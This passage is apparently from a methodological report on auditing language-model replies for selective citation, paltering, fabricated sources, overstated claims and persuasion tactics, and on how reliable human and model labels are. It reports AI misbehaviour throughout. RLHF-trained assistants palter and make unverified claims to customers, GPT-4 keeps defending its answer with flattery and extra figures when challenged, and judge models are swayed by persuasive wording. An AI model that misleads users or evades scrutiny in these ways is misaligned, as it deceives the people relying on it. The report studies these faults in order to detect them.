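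Paltering and selective evidence overlap. The Somna reply would be both if the model meant to mislead, but the answer about safety is only paltering, because it cites no particular trial. Both terms also imply that the speaker knew the answer was misleading, so neither would apply if the model had never come across the other six trials.

### Comparing the reply with the available evidence

An auditor can look for selection in three steps:

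1. **Fix a reference set.** Before reading the reply, list the relevant evidence and write down the rule for including it. For Somna, the rule might be "every completed trial that measured sleep", which gives ten trials.
2. **Match the reply to the set.** Link each statement about evidence to an item on the list. A statement that matches nothing may be a fabrication, and one that matches an item but changes its result is a misrepresentation.
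3. **Compare what the reply cited with what was available.** All four of the cited trials were favourable, compared with four of the ten available.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 210 ways to choose four trials from ten, and only one of them picks exactly the four favourable trials, so a random choice would produce this result about 0.5% of the time (1/210). If the auditor counted the inconclusive trial as favourable, there would be five favourable trials and five ways to choose four of them, which would raise the probability to about 2.4% (5/210).

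Neither figure is the probability that the model selected honestly, because an honest writer doesn't pick trials at random and can legitimately prefer those that are better or more relevant. If the favourable trials had 500 participants each and the others had 15, a doctor might reasonably rely on the large ones.

The inclusion rule also affects the result. Suppose the auditor admits only trials with a placebo group, which leaves the four favourable trials and one unfavourable one. A random choice of four from these five would omit the unfavourable trial 20% of the time, so its omission is only weak evidence of selective citation.

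Models may be able to help grade the trials. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), most of the models' ratings of the strength of evidence in cancer research papers were within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts named different ones, so several models may add less to an assessment than several experts.

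An auditor who controls what the model reads can run a stronger test by giving it the same ten trials twice, with the results swapped the second time so that the large trials become unfavourable. The model should cite the same trials both times if it selects by quality, and different ones if it selects by result.

Without that control, selection can be impossible to prove. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of automated decisions, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £2,000 more". Many explanations may be valid for one decision, so a company can choose the most flattering one. The paper finds that this selection can look just like ordinary variation, even to an auditor with extensive access, and recommends setting rules in advance for how explanations are chosen.

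### Does the source exist?

Fabrication is the easiest of the four faults to check automatically. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on 2,526 academic references, some accurate and others with one of 14 kinds of fault. Without a search tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of faulty references at an academic conference. At that rate, about nine in ten of Sonnet's flags would be false alarms.

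Letting models consult databases did not solve this. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of faults instead of 83.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues caught 99.0% of faults, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, by running their own rule-based program first and passing only the unresolved references to a model. They treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

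In the same study, three models independently judged 132 references. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of 80 fabricated references from real incidents, but for only 32.7% of 52 real papers. Those papers were unusually hard cases, because the benchmark had labelled them as fabricated until an audit corrected the mistake. The 32.7% is therefore a poor guide to how judges treat ordinary references, but several judges can agree on a false accusation.

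People also disagree about what counts as a fabricated citation. Instructions for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference don't count a real paper cited with the wrong venue, while another conference, ICLR, puts citations with badly wrong details in the same category as citations of nonexistent papers. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real but misdescribed works as false accusations, a different citation checker ranked first.

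### Does the source support the claim?

The next check is to compare a claim with the text of its source. Methods vary widely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found 300 evaluation metrics and no common standard in 134 papers on evidence-based text generation.

A claim can also misrepresent a whole body of evidence, even when each citation gives it some support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines this in the work of research agents, which are models that search for documents and write reports with citations. The paper uses "smoothing" to mean drawing a firmer or broader conclusion than the sources justify. For example, one report stated that a technique fundamentally solves the problem of training on data that differ between institutions, when the evidence showed only that it can reduce the problem.

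For each main conclusion, one model searches the report's cited documents for support, and another for limits and contrary findings. The system groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. The table gives results for one of their four sets of research questions.

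| System | Materially smoothed claims | Severely smoothed claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims the judge scored that high. But the differences between systems are large, and every system smoothed at least 22% of its claims on every set of questions.

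Much of the smoothing may occur because the models often cite documents they haven't opened. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so both relied mainly on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped less.

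This method uses the report's own citations as its reference set. It would probably catch a report that cited all ten Somna trials and concluded that Somna works. But the Somna reply cites only four trials, so the method would compare it with just those four and find little wrong.

### What is missing?

To find evidence that a text never mentions, a detector needs a wider reference set. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, built theirs from other outlets' coverage of the same event. They pool the statements from all the articles about an event, identify the important ones and subtract those that a given article contains. In their notation:

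c = I − d

Here, I is the set of important statements about the event, d is the set of statements in the article, and c is what the article left out. In the Somna example, I would be the ten trial results, d would be the four in the reply, and c would be the other six.

Their best model had an F1 of about 89% at judging whether a statement is important, which is only one part of detecting cherry-picking. Its accuracy was 90%, compared with about 65% for a model that called every statement important.

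Fact-checking datasets have a related category, the half-truth. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines it as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would change its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will provide them. Existing labels often combine this fault with others. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes the "Half True" label on the fact-checking site PolitiFact as covering partly accurate statements that omit important details or take things out of context. The Somna sentence about the trials is entirely accurate, so it fits that label badly.

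The AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset puts conflicting evidence and cherry-picking in a single class. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that several prototypes had F1 scores near zero on this class, partly because fewer than 7% of the training examples belonged to it. Combining the two is also a mistake because evidence can conflict without anyone hiding it. A rule in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) has the same weakness. It flags possible cherry-picking when certain pieces of evidence appear inconsistent, so it could flag an honest summary of all ten Somna trials.

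Other detectors are designed to describe the omission. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with related coverage and uses a language model to sort the omissions it finds into types. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of affected groups, while real news more often left out complexity. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact, which would suit an audit because a person can check "five other trials were unfavourable" much more easily than a score.

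Judges often miss omissions and other faults in long reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted one fault in each of 200 reports, sometimes by omitting evidence. The best judge scored the original above the altered version only 47.5% of the time, counting ties as failures. When GPT-5.4 judged only the relevant passage, its success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and omissions were among the faults that became easier to detect.

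### Paltering in a simulated shop

Researchers can avoid searching for evidence a model left out by supplying the evidence themselves. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop in which the customer saw only prices, while the assistant also had details of the products' features. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, and measured four forms of it: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers), paltering and unverified claims. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence. It may be true, so the category is broader than fabrication.

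In one scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Options A and C have one, and option B's filter type is unspecified. At first, the assistant correctly recommended C ($302) as the cheapest option with the filter. After further training, it promoted B ($268) as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and never mentioned that C definitely had the filter.

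The further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. In this case, it rewarded immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant had been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
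| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues calculated a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model internally assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the user. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions closely follow its beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, so the model's assertions had become less closely tied to its beliefs.

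Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop and became more harmful. On the study's scale for the value of customers' choices, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after, while the loss associated with unverified claims barely changed. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering increased by only 7.9%. The RLHF experiments used two small Llama models from 2023 and 2024, so they show what this kind of training can do but provide little evidence of how often current chatbots palter.

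People found paltering hard to recognise. Ten participants judged each of 30 conversations, and their agreement on paltering was only 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They read only the conversation, not the assistant's private instructions, so they could not check what it had left out.

### Who chooses the reference set?

For a medical question, an auditor can start with trial registries and published reviews. For language models that screen studies for such reviews, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends setting a limit in advance on how much relevant evidence the screening may miss. The people affected should set this limit based on the consequences of missing a study. The paper also calls for data on how many studies human screeners miss, since even an expert's list may be incomplete.

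On a question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, people disagree about what is relevant as well as about the answer. A shopkeeper may want sales figures, and a parent may want accident rates. Jaradat and colleagues had a faculty member and nine doctoral students from one university lab judge importance. The researchers discarded examples on which fewer than 75% of annotators agreed, which made the labels more consistent but removed the most contested statements. A reference set built from news coverage also misses anything every outlet ignored.

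When a question is contested, an auditor could ask people on each side to nominate evidence, then publish the lists and test the model's reply against each one. A finding that the reply is selective is fairly secure if it holds for every list, but if it holds for only one, the sides may simply disagree about which evidence is relevant.

### Advocacy and hidden selection

An auditor needs to read the request as well as the reply, because users sometimes want a one-sided answer. A user who asks for the strongest case for Somna should expect to read about the four favourable trials, although inventing or distorting a trial would still be wrong. If the user asks instead whether Somna works, they will probably assume that the answer reflects all the evidence.

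Requested advocacy can also reach people who did not request it. If a user asks for a message to persuade their sister to try Somna, the user knows it is one-sided, but the sister may not.

The user may also not know that someone else has asked for advocacy. A company can instruct its assistant to promote a product, and customers normally cannot see those instructions. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, GPT-4o-mini's paltering rose by 9.7% and its unverified claims by 26.1%. An auditor who sees only the conversation might attribute the missing Somna trials to poor research, when the company had told the assistant to leave them out.

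## How reliable the labels are

Two careful annotators can read the same reply and label its tactics differently, and the automated judges that replace them in large audits also make mistakes. Auditors who ignore these errors can misstate how common a tactic is or rank two models in the wrong order.

### How far people agree

Argumentation schemes are hard to label consistently. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues review several attempts in *Annotating Argument Schemes* (2020). In one, annotators with little training had a kappa of only 0.10, which rose to 0.31 after further training with better guidelines. Another team reduced Walton's list to three broad schemes and still had kappas ranging from 0.36 to 0.85. A third team merged its labels into four, apparently just to improve agreement, and then reported raw percentage agreement, not corrected for chance.

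Visser and colleagues studied 505 arguments from the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Two trained annotators used a decision tree to choose from 60 of Walton's schemes and left only 14 arguments unclassified. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues describe the agreement on arguments from the 2016 debates as substantial. The kappa for Walton's schemes was 0.72.

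That kappa is good for such a long list of schemes, but it depends mostly on the common ones. Both annotators labelled only about 10% of the arguments, roughly 50. In the whole debate, argument from example occurred 81 times, analogy eight times and expert opinion three times. The shared sample probably contained at most one appeal to expert opinion, so the kappa doesn't measure how reliably people would label the mention of specialists in the Somna reply.

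The table compares this figure with others from studies in which people labelled arguments or conversations.

| What people labelled | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Walton's schemes in election debates | Visser and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Sound arguments that share a fallacy's scheme, other arguments, and non-arguments | Singh and colleagues | 0.74 |
| 40 persuasion techniques in chatbot replies | Poungpeth and colleagues | 0.60 macro, 0.85 micro |
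| The same techniques in Reddit comments | Poungpeth and colleagues | 0.91 macro, 0.91 micro |
| Whether a critical question is useful | Calvo Figueras and Agerri | 0.54 |
| Answers to critical questions | Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence | 0.42 |
| Paltering | Liang and colleagues | 0.11 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

People seem to agree more on the form of a passage than on its merits, though the studies differ too much for a strict ranking. Singh and colleagues' annotators had a high overall kappa, but their agreement was 0.50 on the one category that required them to accept an argument as sound. This means that when one annotator chose that category, the other did so about half the time.

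Some of the higher figures may also be too high. Poungpeth and colleagues had two experts label the texts separately and then discuss their disagreements, and they report their kappas as the result of this process. If they calculated the kappas after the discussion, the experts' independent agreement was lower.

In *SLURG*, Blanco, D'Souza and two colleagues (2025) each labelled fallacies in 150 forum posts about the war in Ukraine, using only MAFALDA's three broad groups. They measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the amount of text both had marked by the amount at least one had marked. Three of them averaged above 0.69, and the fourth between 0.51 and 0.53. But they counted two annotators as agreeing perfectly whenever neither used a label, so posts without fallacies raised the averages.

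Persuasion techniques are no easier to label consistently. Jaipersaud and colleagues cite work on news articles that also found low agreement among annotators. Piskorski and colleagues assigned two annotators to each document in their Slavic corpus and had a third person, a curator, correct the labels. This makes the labels more consistent, but another curator might have made different corrections.

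### Why annotators disagree

Overlapping labels are one cause of disagreement between annotators. Clinton argued that anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. Visser and colleagues label this argument "practical reasoning from analogy" in their corpus. Their list of schemes also has separate entries for analogy, practical reasoning and danger appeal, and an annotator could make a case for any of them.

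Annotators also disagree about where a move begins and ends, or whether there is a move at all. Visser and colleagues discuss a passage in which Trump supports a claim about immigration mostly by repeating it. An annotator who treats each repetition as a reason will find several arguments where another finds one. Annotators can also misread the word "so", because it sometimes introduces a conclusion and sometimes just continues a story. Four annotators divided the wider set of debates into claims and links before anyone chose a scheme, and their kappa was 0.61.

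One move can also contain another. In Blanco and colleagues' example, an annotator marked a threatening sentence as an appeal to emotion and marked the phrase "a Russian troll" inside it as an attack on credibility. Another annotator might reasonably have marked only one of the two.

Unstated premises leave further room for interpretation. For example, "Sleep specialists recommend Somna" can be read in two ways. It is an argument from expert opinion if the missing premise is that specialists know what works, but it is closer to an appeal to popularity if the premise is that a product so many professionals favour must be good.

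Other labels require annotators to know something the text leaves out. Piskorski and colleagues explain that annotators can recognise a straw man only if they remember what the opponent said. To recognise causal oversimplification, they have to think of the causes the speaker omitted. Two annotators with different knowledge of the subject may therefore label the same sentence differently.

Labels also depend on what annotators know and believe. Blanco and colleagues found that the slang in the posts they studied carried pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian meanings that kept changing, so annotators needed to know both the war and the forums. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism and used a label for leading questions, which take a premise for granted. An annotator who accepts the premise is probably less likely to notice it.

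Better guidelines can reduce these problems, but some passages can reasonably be read in two ways. Blanco and colleagues tested a language model only on posts where agreement exceeded 0.80. This gave them cleaner labels but removed the posts that people found hardest, so the model's score may overstate how well it would do on forum posts in general.

### How well judges match people

Poungpeth and colleagues chose their judge by testing three models against the experts' labels for 53 replies. They tried each model with two prompts and three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at a temperature of 0. It could name up to three techniques per reply, and the researchers counted a technique as present if either expert had marked it.

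The judge's "accuracy@3" was 98.1%, which by the usual definition means that at least one of its labels was right in 52 of the 53 replies. Its "precision@3" was only 58.3%, so around four in ten of its labels may have matched neither expert. Part of this shortfall could come from the usual formula, which always divides by three, so a reply with only two techniques could score at most 67%. Even so, an auditor can't assume that each of the judge's labels is correct.

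The same model did worse on Reddit comments, with an accuracy@3 of 73.3% and a precision@3 of 60.8%, although the human experts had agreed more closely on those. If an audit compares chatbots with people, some of the difference it finds may therefore come from the judge model being less accurate on people's writing.

In Jaipersaud and colleagues' results, agreement varied widely between questions. When GPT-4 and a person named the strategies in charity appeals, their kappa was 0.33. When GPT-4 judged whether persuasion had succeeded in a sample of 50 synthetic conversations, its labels had a kappa of 0.80 with the actual outcomes. The last reply in those conversations usually made the outcome obvious, whereas no single sentence shows whether an appeal relies on logic or credibility.

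Piskorski and colleagues asked five language models to identify the six broad persuasion strategies in sentences, without giving them any examples. The micro-averaged F1 ranged from about 0.25 to 0.40, depending on the model and the language. The models found manipulative wording and attacks on reputation more easily than distraction. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so current ones may do better.

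Frantzi and colleagues report much closer agreement. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the main researcher's labels an average of 92.1% of the time across 19 test conversations. Agreement with a second human coder was 90.1%. But these are raw percentages, and many of the labels applied to nearly every conversation.

### Rare and near-universal labels

Kappa can be very low when two annotators give almost every item the same label, even if they seldom disagree. Frantzi and colleagues' results include several examples.

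| Label | Conversations the researcher marked | Raw agreement with judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of the user | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 0.64 |
| New evidence | 17 of 19 | 84.2% | −0.08 |
| Leading questions | 19 of 19 | 89.5% | 0.00 |
| Hedging | 14 of 19 | 89.5% | 0.73 |
| Evasive change of subject | 3 of 19 | 89.5% | 0.46 |

The judge found validation in all 19 conversations, and the researcher found it in 18. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the researcher just as often, so kappa is 0. Sycophancy has the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.64, because the judge also found no sycophancy in the one conversation where the researcher found none. The difference between the two kappas depends on a couple of conversations.

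Frantzi and colleagues reasonably treat these low kappas as uninformative, but the high raw agreement is not very informative either. The judge found new evidence in both conversations where the researcher found none, so the test gives no sign that the judge can tell when new evidence is absent. Raw agreement also hides the fact that the judge caught only one of the three changes of subject.

High agreement between judges can also be misleading when a label is rare. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect claims with whataboutism, personal attacks or irrelevant topics, and two judges labelled the 23,990 replies. One label, "soft refusal", covered replies that supplied the deflection but undercut it with disclaimers. The judges agreed on 94.7% of replies, but the label applied to only about 5%, so they could agree on most replies without agreeing on which ones were soft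 refusals.

If each judge marked 5% of the replies at random, both would mark 0.25% and both would leave 90.25% unmarked, so they would agree by chance on 90.5%. With raw agreement of 94.7%, kappa is then (0.947 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.44, close to the published 0.45. With the same raw agreement on a label that applied to half the replies, kappa would be 0.89.

Kanke also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share p of the items, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), or 0.095 here. AC1 is therefore (0.947 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or 0.94.

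A reader who sees only one of these numbers could think the label is dubious or excellent, depending on which one. In 1,000 replies, each judge would mark about 50 as soft refusals, but they would have only about 24 of those in common. The judges therefore agree very well on most replies but rather poorly on which ones are soft refusals, which should concern an auditor who wants to study them.

Small samples make this worse. If each of Poungpeth and colleagues' experts had marked a rare technique once, in different replies, they would have agreed on 51 of the 53 replies, but kappa would be slightly below zero. A few such techniques can lower a macro average, which may partly explain why the study's macro average was so much lower than its micro average.

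### When two judges agree

Kanke had no human labels to compare against, and points out that agreement between the judges shows consistency rather than correctness. Two judges could both flag every appeal to expert opinion as a fallacy and have a kappa of 1 while being wrong about every sound appeal.

Kanke considers soft refusal and red herrings the categories where judges are most likely to make the same mistakes, because judges have to interpret each reply in context. The judges' kappa was 0.68 for red herrings, compared with 0.97 for outright refusals. Kanke therefore treats the rates for the subtler categories as provisional until people have checked them.

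Auditors can test accuracy more directly by planting items whose answers they already know. Singh and colleagues hid eight benchmark fallacies among the arguments they gave three human annotators. Two annotators caught seven and the third caught six. An auditor could do the same with a judge, but should also plant sound arguments to check that the judge isn't flagging everything.

### Correcting a count for errors

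Once auditors have estimated a detector's recall and false-positive rate, they can work out how its errors affect a count:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 20% of a model's arguments are fallacious and the detector has a recall of 80%. The table uses two false-positive rates that Singh and colleagues measured for one classifier, one on a benchmark's ordinary valid arguments and the other on sound arguments with the same schemes as the fallacies.

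| Share of all arguments | False-positive rate 16.6% | False-positive rate 58.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious and flagged | 16% | 16% |
| Sound but flagged | 13% | 47% |
| Observed rate | 29% | 63% |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 55% | 25% |

Both columns describe the same model, but one audit would report that 29% of its arguments are fallacious and the other would report 63%. These figures are only illustrative, since the 20% and 80% are invented and neither false-positive rate comes from chatbot replies.

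Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The correction then gives 20% for both observed rates. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works best with a good detector, because a poor one makes the denominator small, which magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate by about 1.6 points in the first column and 4.7 in the second. If the estimate is negative, the auditor probably measured the false-positive rate on material unlike the replies.

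A detector with the same error rates for every model would still rank the models correctly, provided its recall was higher than its false-positive rate. But error rates can differ between models. Suppose recall is 80% for both model A and model B, but the detector tends to mistake citations of real medical guidelines for false appeals to authority. If model B often cites these guidelines and model A seldom cites anyone, the detector will have a higher false-positive rate on model B.

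| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of fallacies | 25% | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 25% |
| Observed rate | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate using the average false-positive rate | 16% | 25% |
| Estimate using each model's own rate | 25% | 15% |

Model B commits fewer fallacies than the other model but is labeled as committing more. Correcting both counts with the average false-positive rate, 17.5%, still ranks the models in the wrong order. The ranking is correct only when each count is adjusted with the labeling error rates for that model, so auditors need to check a sample of labels from each model they compare.

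### Prompts, families and persuasive wording

Changing a judge's prompt can change its error rates, as Singh and colleagues found when they asked a yes-or-no question instead of giving a list of fallacies. In Poungpeth and colleagues' early tests, GPT-5 mini named more techniques than the experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash named fewer, so the researchers asked for up to three techniques per reply. That limit also affects the results, because any technique beyond the third isn't counted.

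The choice of threshold can also change the measured rate. Frantzi and colleagues' prompt defines a conversation as sycophantic if it meets at least two of several conditions, one of which is five or more instances of validation. If they had required ten, they might have found a lower rate of sycophancy in the same conversations.

Choosing the best of many prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. Poungpeth and colleagues compared 18 combinations of model, prompt and temperature on the same 53 replies, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck. Frantzi and colleagues avoided this by refining their prompt on 38 conversations and testing it on 19 others.

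A judge may also favour models from its own family. Kanke cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that found this bias, and used judges from two developers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, to reduce it. But the audited models still included one from each judge's family, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Poungpeth and colleagues used one of the five models they audited as the judge. Frantzi and colleagues deliberately used a Gemini model to judge conversations with GPT-4o.

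Hiding the name of the model that wrote a reply may not stop a judge from recognising it. In Kanke's study, Claude's replies averaged 493 tokens and Grok's 65, so length alone could be a clue. Auditors can check for favouritism by having two judges label every reply. If one judge is stricter overall, it should flag more replies from every model. If each judge is more lenient than the other only towards models from its own family, favouritism is a likely explanation, and a third judge from an unrelated family can help show which of the two is biased.

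Persuasive wording is a particular risk to the labels' reliability because the judge has to read the text it is assessing. Research from 2026 suggests that language models are vulnerable to it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, persuasive text turned correct answers into wrong ones, and in *Certainty robustness*, bare assertions did the same. Debates seldom helped the weaker judges studied by Carro and colleagues.

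The models in these experiments answered questions or chose between claims, so the size of the effect on tactic labels is uncertain. The effect is probably larger for judgements about whether an argument is sound than for the names of techniques, since a judge can identify an appeal to experts without accepting it.

An auditor can test for this by changing a reply's tone but not its content. One version of the Somna reply might mention the four trials plainly, and another might introduce them as "a careful and balanced summary of the evidence". Both omit the same six trials. If the judge has the full list of trials and flags only the plain version as selective, the wording has influenced its label.

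### What an audit should publish

Readers need enough detail to check an audit's counts and recalculate them:

- **The instructions:** the definitions, the full prompt, the model version and settings, any limit on labels per reply, and whether the unit is a move, a reply or a conversation.
- **The human check:** who the annotators were, how many items they labelled from each audited model, and how far they agreed before discussing their answers.
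- **Counts for each label:** how many items both the person and the judge marked, how many only one of them marked, and how many neither did. Readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1, precision and recall from these four numbers.
- **Errors on hard cases:** the false-positive rate on sound arguments that use the same schemes as the fallacies, separately from the rate on ordinary text.
- **Both rates:** the observed rate and the corrected one, with the uncertainty in each.
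- **Alternative runs:** the results with a reworded prompt and with a judge from another family.
- **The original labels:** each annotator's own choices, including the ones a curator or a discussion later changed.

The human check often has to be larger than those in the studies above. In the earlier example, the observed rate was 29% and the true rate was 20%. If the auditor had estimated the false-positive rate of 16.6% from 100 sound arguments, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, and the corrected rate could be from 10% to 28%, even if the other figures were exact. With 1,000 sound arguments, the range would narrow to between 17% and 23%.

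## What audits have found in model replies

The study closest to the Somna exchange is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. They studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to compare a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When the consultants questioned its analysis, GPT-4 kept its recommendation and argued for it more forcefully. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

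### Consultants challenge GPT-4

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, while Walsh mentions 72. The study included 244 in total, of whom 72 tried to validate GPT-4's output by checking facts, exposing inconsistencies or disagreeing outright. The other 70% or so raised no challenge. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 validation attempts, an average of just under two per person who tried.

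The researchers also logged 4,339 prompts. Walsh attributes these to the 72 consultants, which would mean about 60 prompts each. If they came from all 244, the average would be about 18. Either way, the 132 attempts are probably a small part of the log.

The researchers grouped GPT-4's tactics under Aristotle's three appeals:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it |
|---|---|
| Ethos (credibility) | Apologised for errors but described them as minor; displayed its calculations; blamed the user ("it seems you did not provide any financial data") |
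| Logos (logic) | Compared the brands using data; cited precise-looking figures; reframed its analysis to support the same conclusion |
| Pathos (emotion) | Echoed the consultant's wording; agreed with them ("You are correct in your assessment"); wrote "we", as if to a partner; expressed confidence about the outcome |

According to Walsh, the defence escalated in three steps:

1. **More information.** GPT-4 flooded the conversation with statistics and other material that supported its original conclusion.
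2. **More warmth.** If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised effort and transparency.
3. **A wider mix.** If the questions continued, it combined claims about its credibility, restatements of its logic and attempts at rapport, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch.

The Somna reply goes through the first two steps in a single message, with four trials followed by an apology and praise.

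The first step is hard to interpret because many consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a model that responds with more figures has done what they asked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data that users had not requested, which is better evidence of escalation. The best evidence would be a comparison with neutral follow-ups, such as "tell me more". If GPT-4 produced just as many statistics after those, the challenge would not explain the increase.

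The cause is also uncertain. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 affirm users and escalate when challenged because they are designed for "adoption and stickiness". That may be right, but researchers cannot tell from one finished model which part of its design or training produced the behaviour. They would need to compare versions of the model that were trained differently.

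### Downes's objections

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, raised several objections to the study.

He finds its account of rhetoric dated because it relies on categories from ancient Greece, but their loose fit matters more than their age. In Walsh's account, apologies are appeals to credibility in the list of tactics but part of the "emotional" second step in the escalation. An auditor who counted ethos and pathos separately could get different totals depending on which description they followed.

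Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Graders marked recommendations against the researchers' official answer, but that only shows which brand the case's designers had in mind. A consultant or a model could have sensible reasons for choosing another.

Downes's most interesting objection is that GPT-4 responded as people do when told to validate an answer. He says a business student might defend their work against a professor too, especially one who called the defence "persuasion bombing". The name does assume that the defence is an attack. Defending an answer is reasonable if the defence deals with the criticism. If a consultant points out that two revenue figures conflict, a good reply explains or corrects the conflict, while a bad one apologises and adds a table about something else. Counting appeals to logic would not distinguish the two replies, so the study's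 categories alone are not enough to answer his objection.

He is plainly right that the model is old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study tested no other.

### Newer models under challenge

On November 4, 2026, the *Harvard Gazette* reported that persuasion bombing can make experts go along with mistakes, according to Newsroom America's *Harvard Gazette Highlights 'Persuasion Bombing' Risk as AI Spreads in Workplaces* (2026).

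Kellogg said that GPT-4 "didn't concede" when consultants pushed back, in a remark quoted by MIT Sloan (2025), and Skills4Good AI reports that it never did in 132 attempts. Other tests show that some newer models have the opposite fault and give way too easily. The 14 models that Alnasser and colleagues tested kept their claim in only 65% of replies to a challenge. In *Certainty robustness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned most of its correct answers after simply being told it was wrong.

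These results don't show that persuasion bombing has gone away. Both newer studies used questions with definite answers, and the models' first answers in Alnasser and colleagues' study were nearly all correct. The consultants, by contrast, were disputing a business judgement, sometimes with good reason, and could challenge the model repeatedly. A current model might concede a date at once but still defend an investment recommendation through several rounds of objections.

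### Everyday conversations

*Spontaneous Persuasion*, the study of everyday conversations by Poungpeth and colleagues, tested newer models on questions closer to ordinary requests for advice. The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, covering marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and condensed each post into a one-sentence question. A simulated user then continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, telling an anecdote, asking for facts, correcting the model or arguing with it.

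The researchers tested each of five models on every combination of question and style, once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be as persuasive as possible, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2). They prompted the user and the model separately so that telling the user to argue would not also make the model argumentative.

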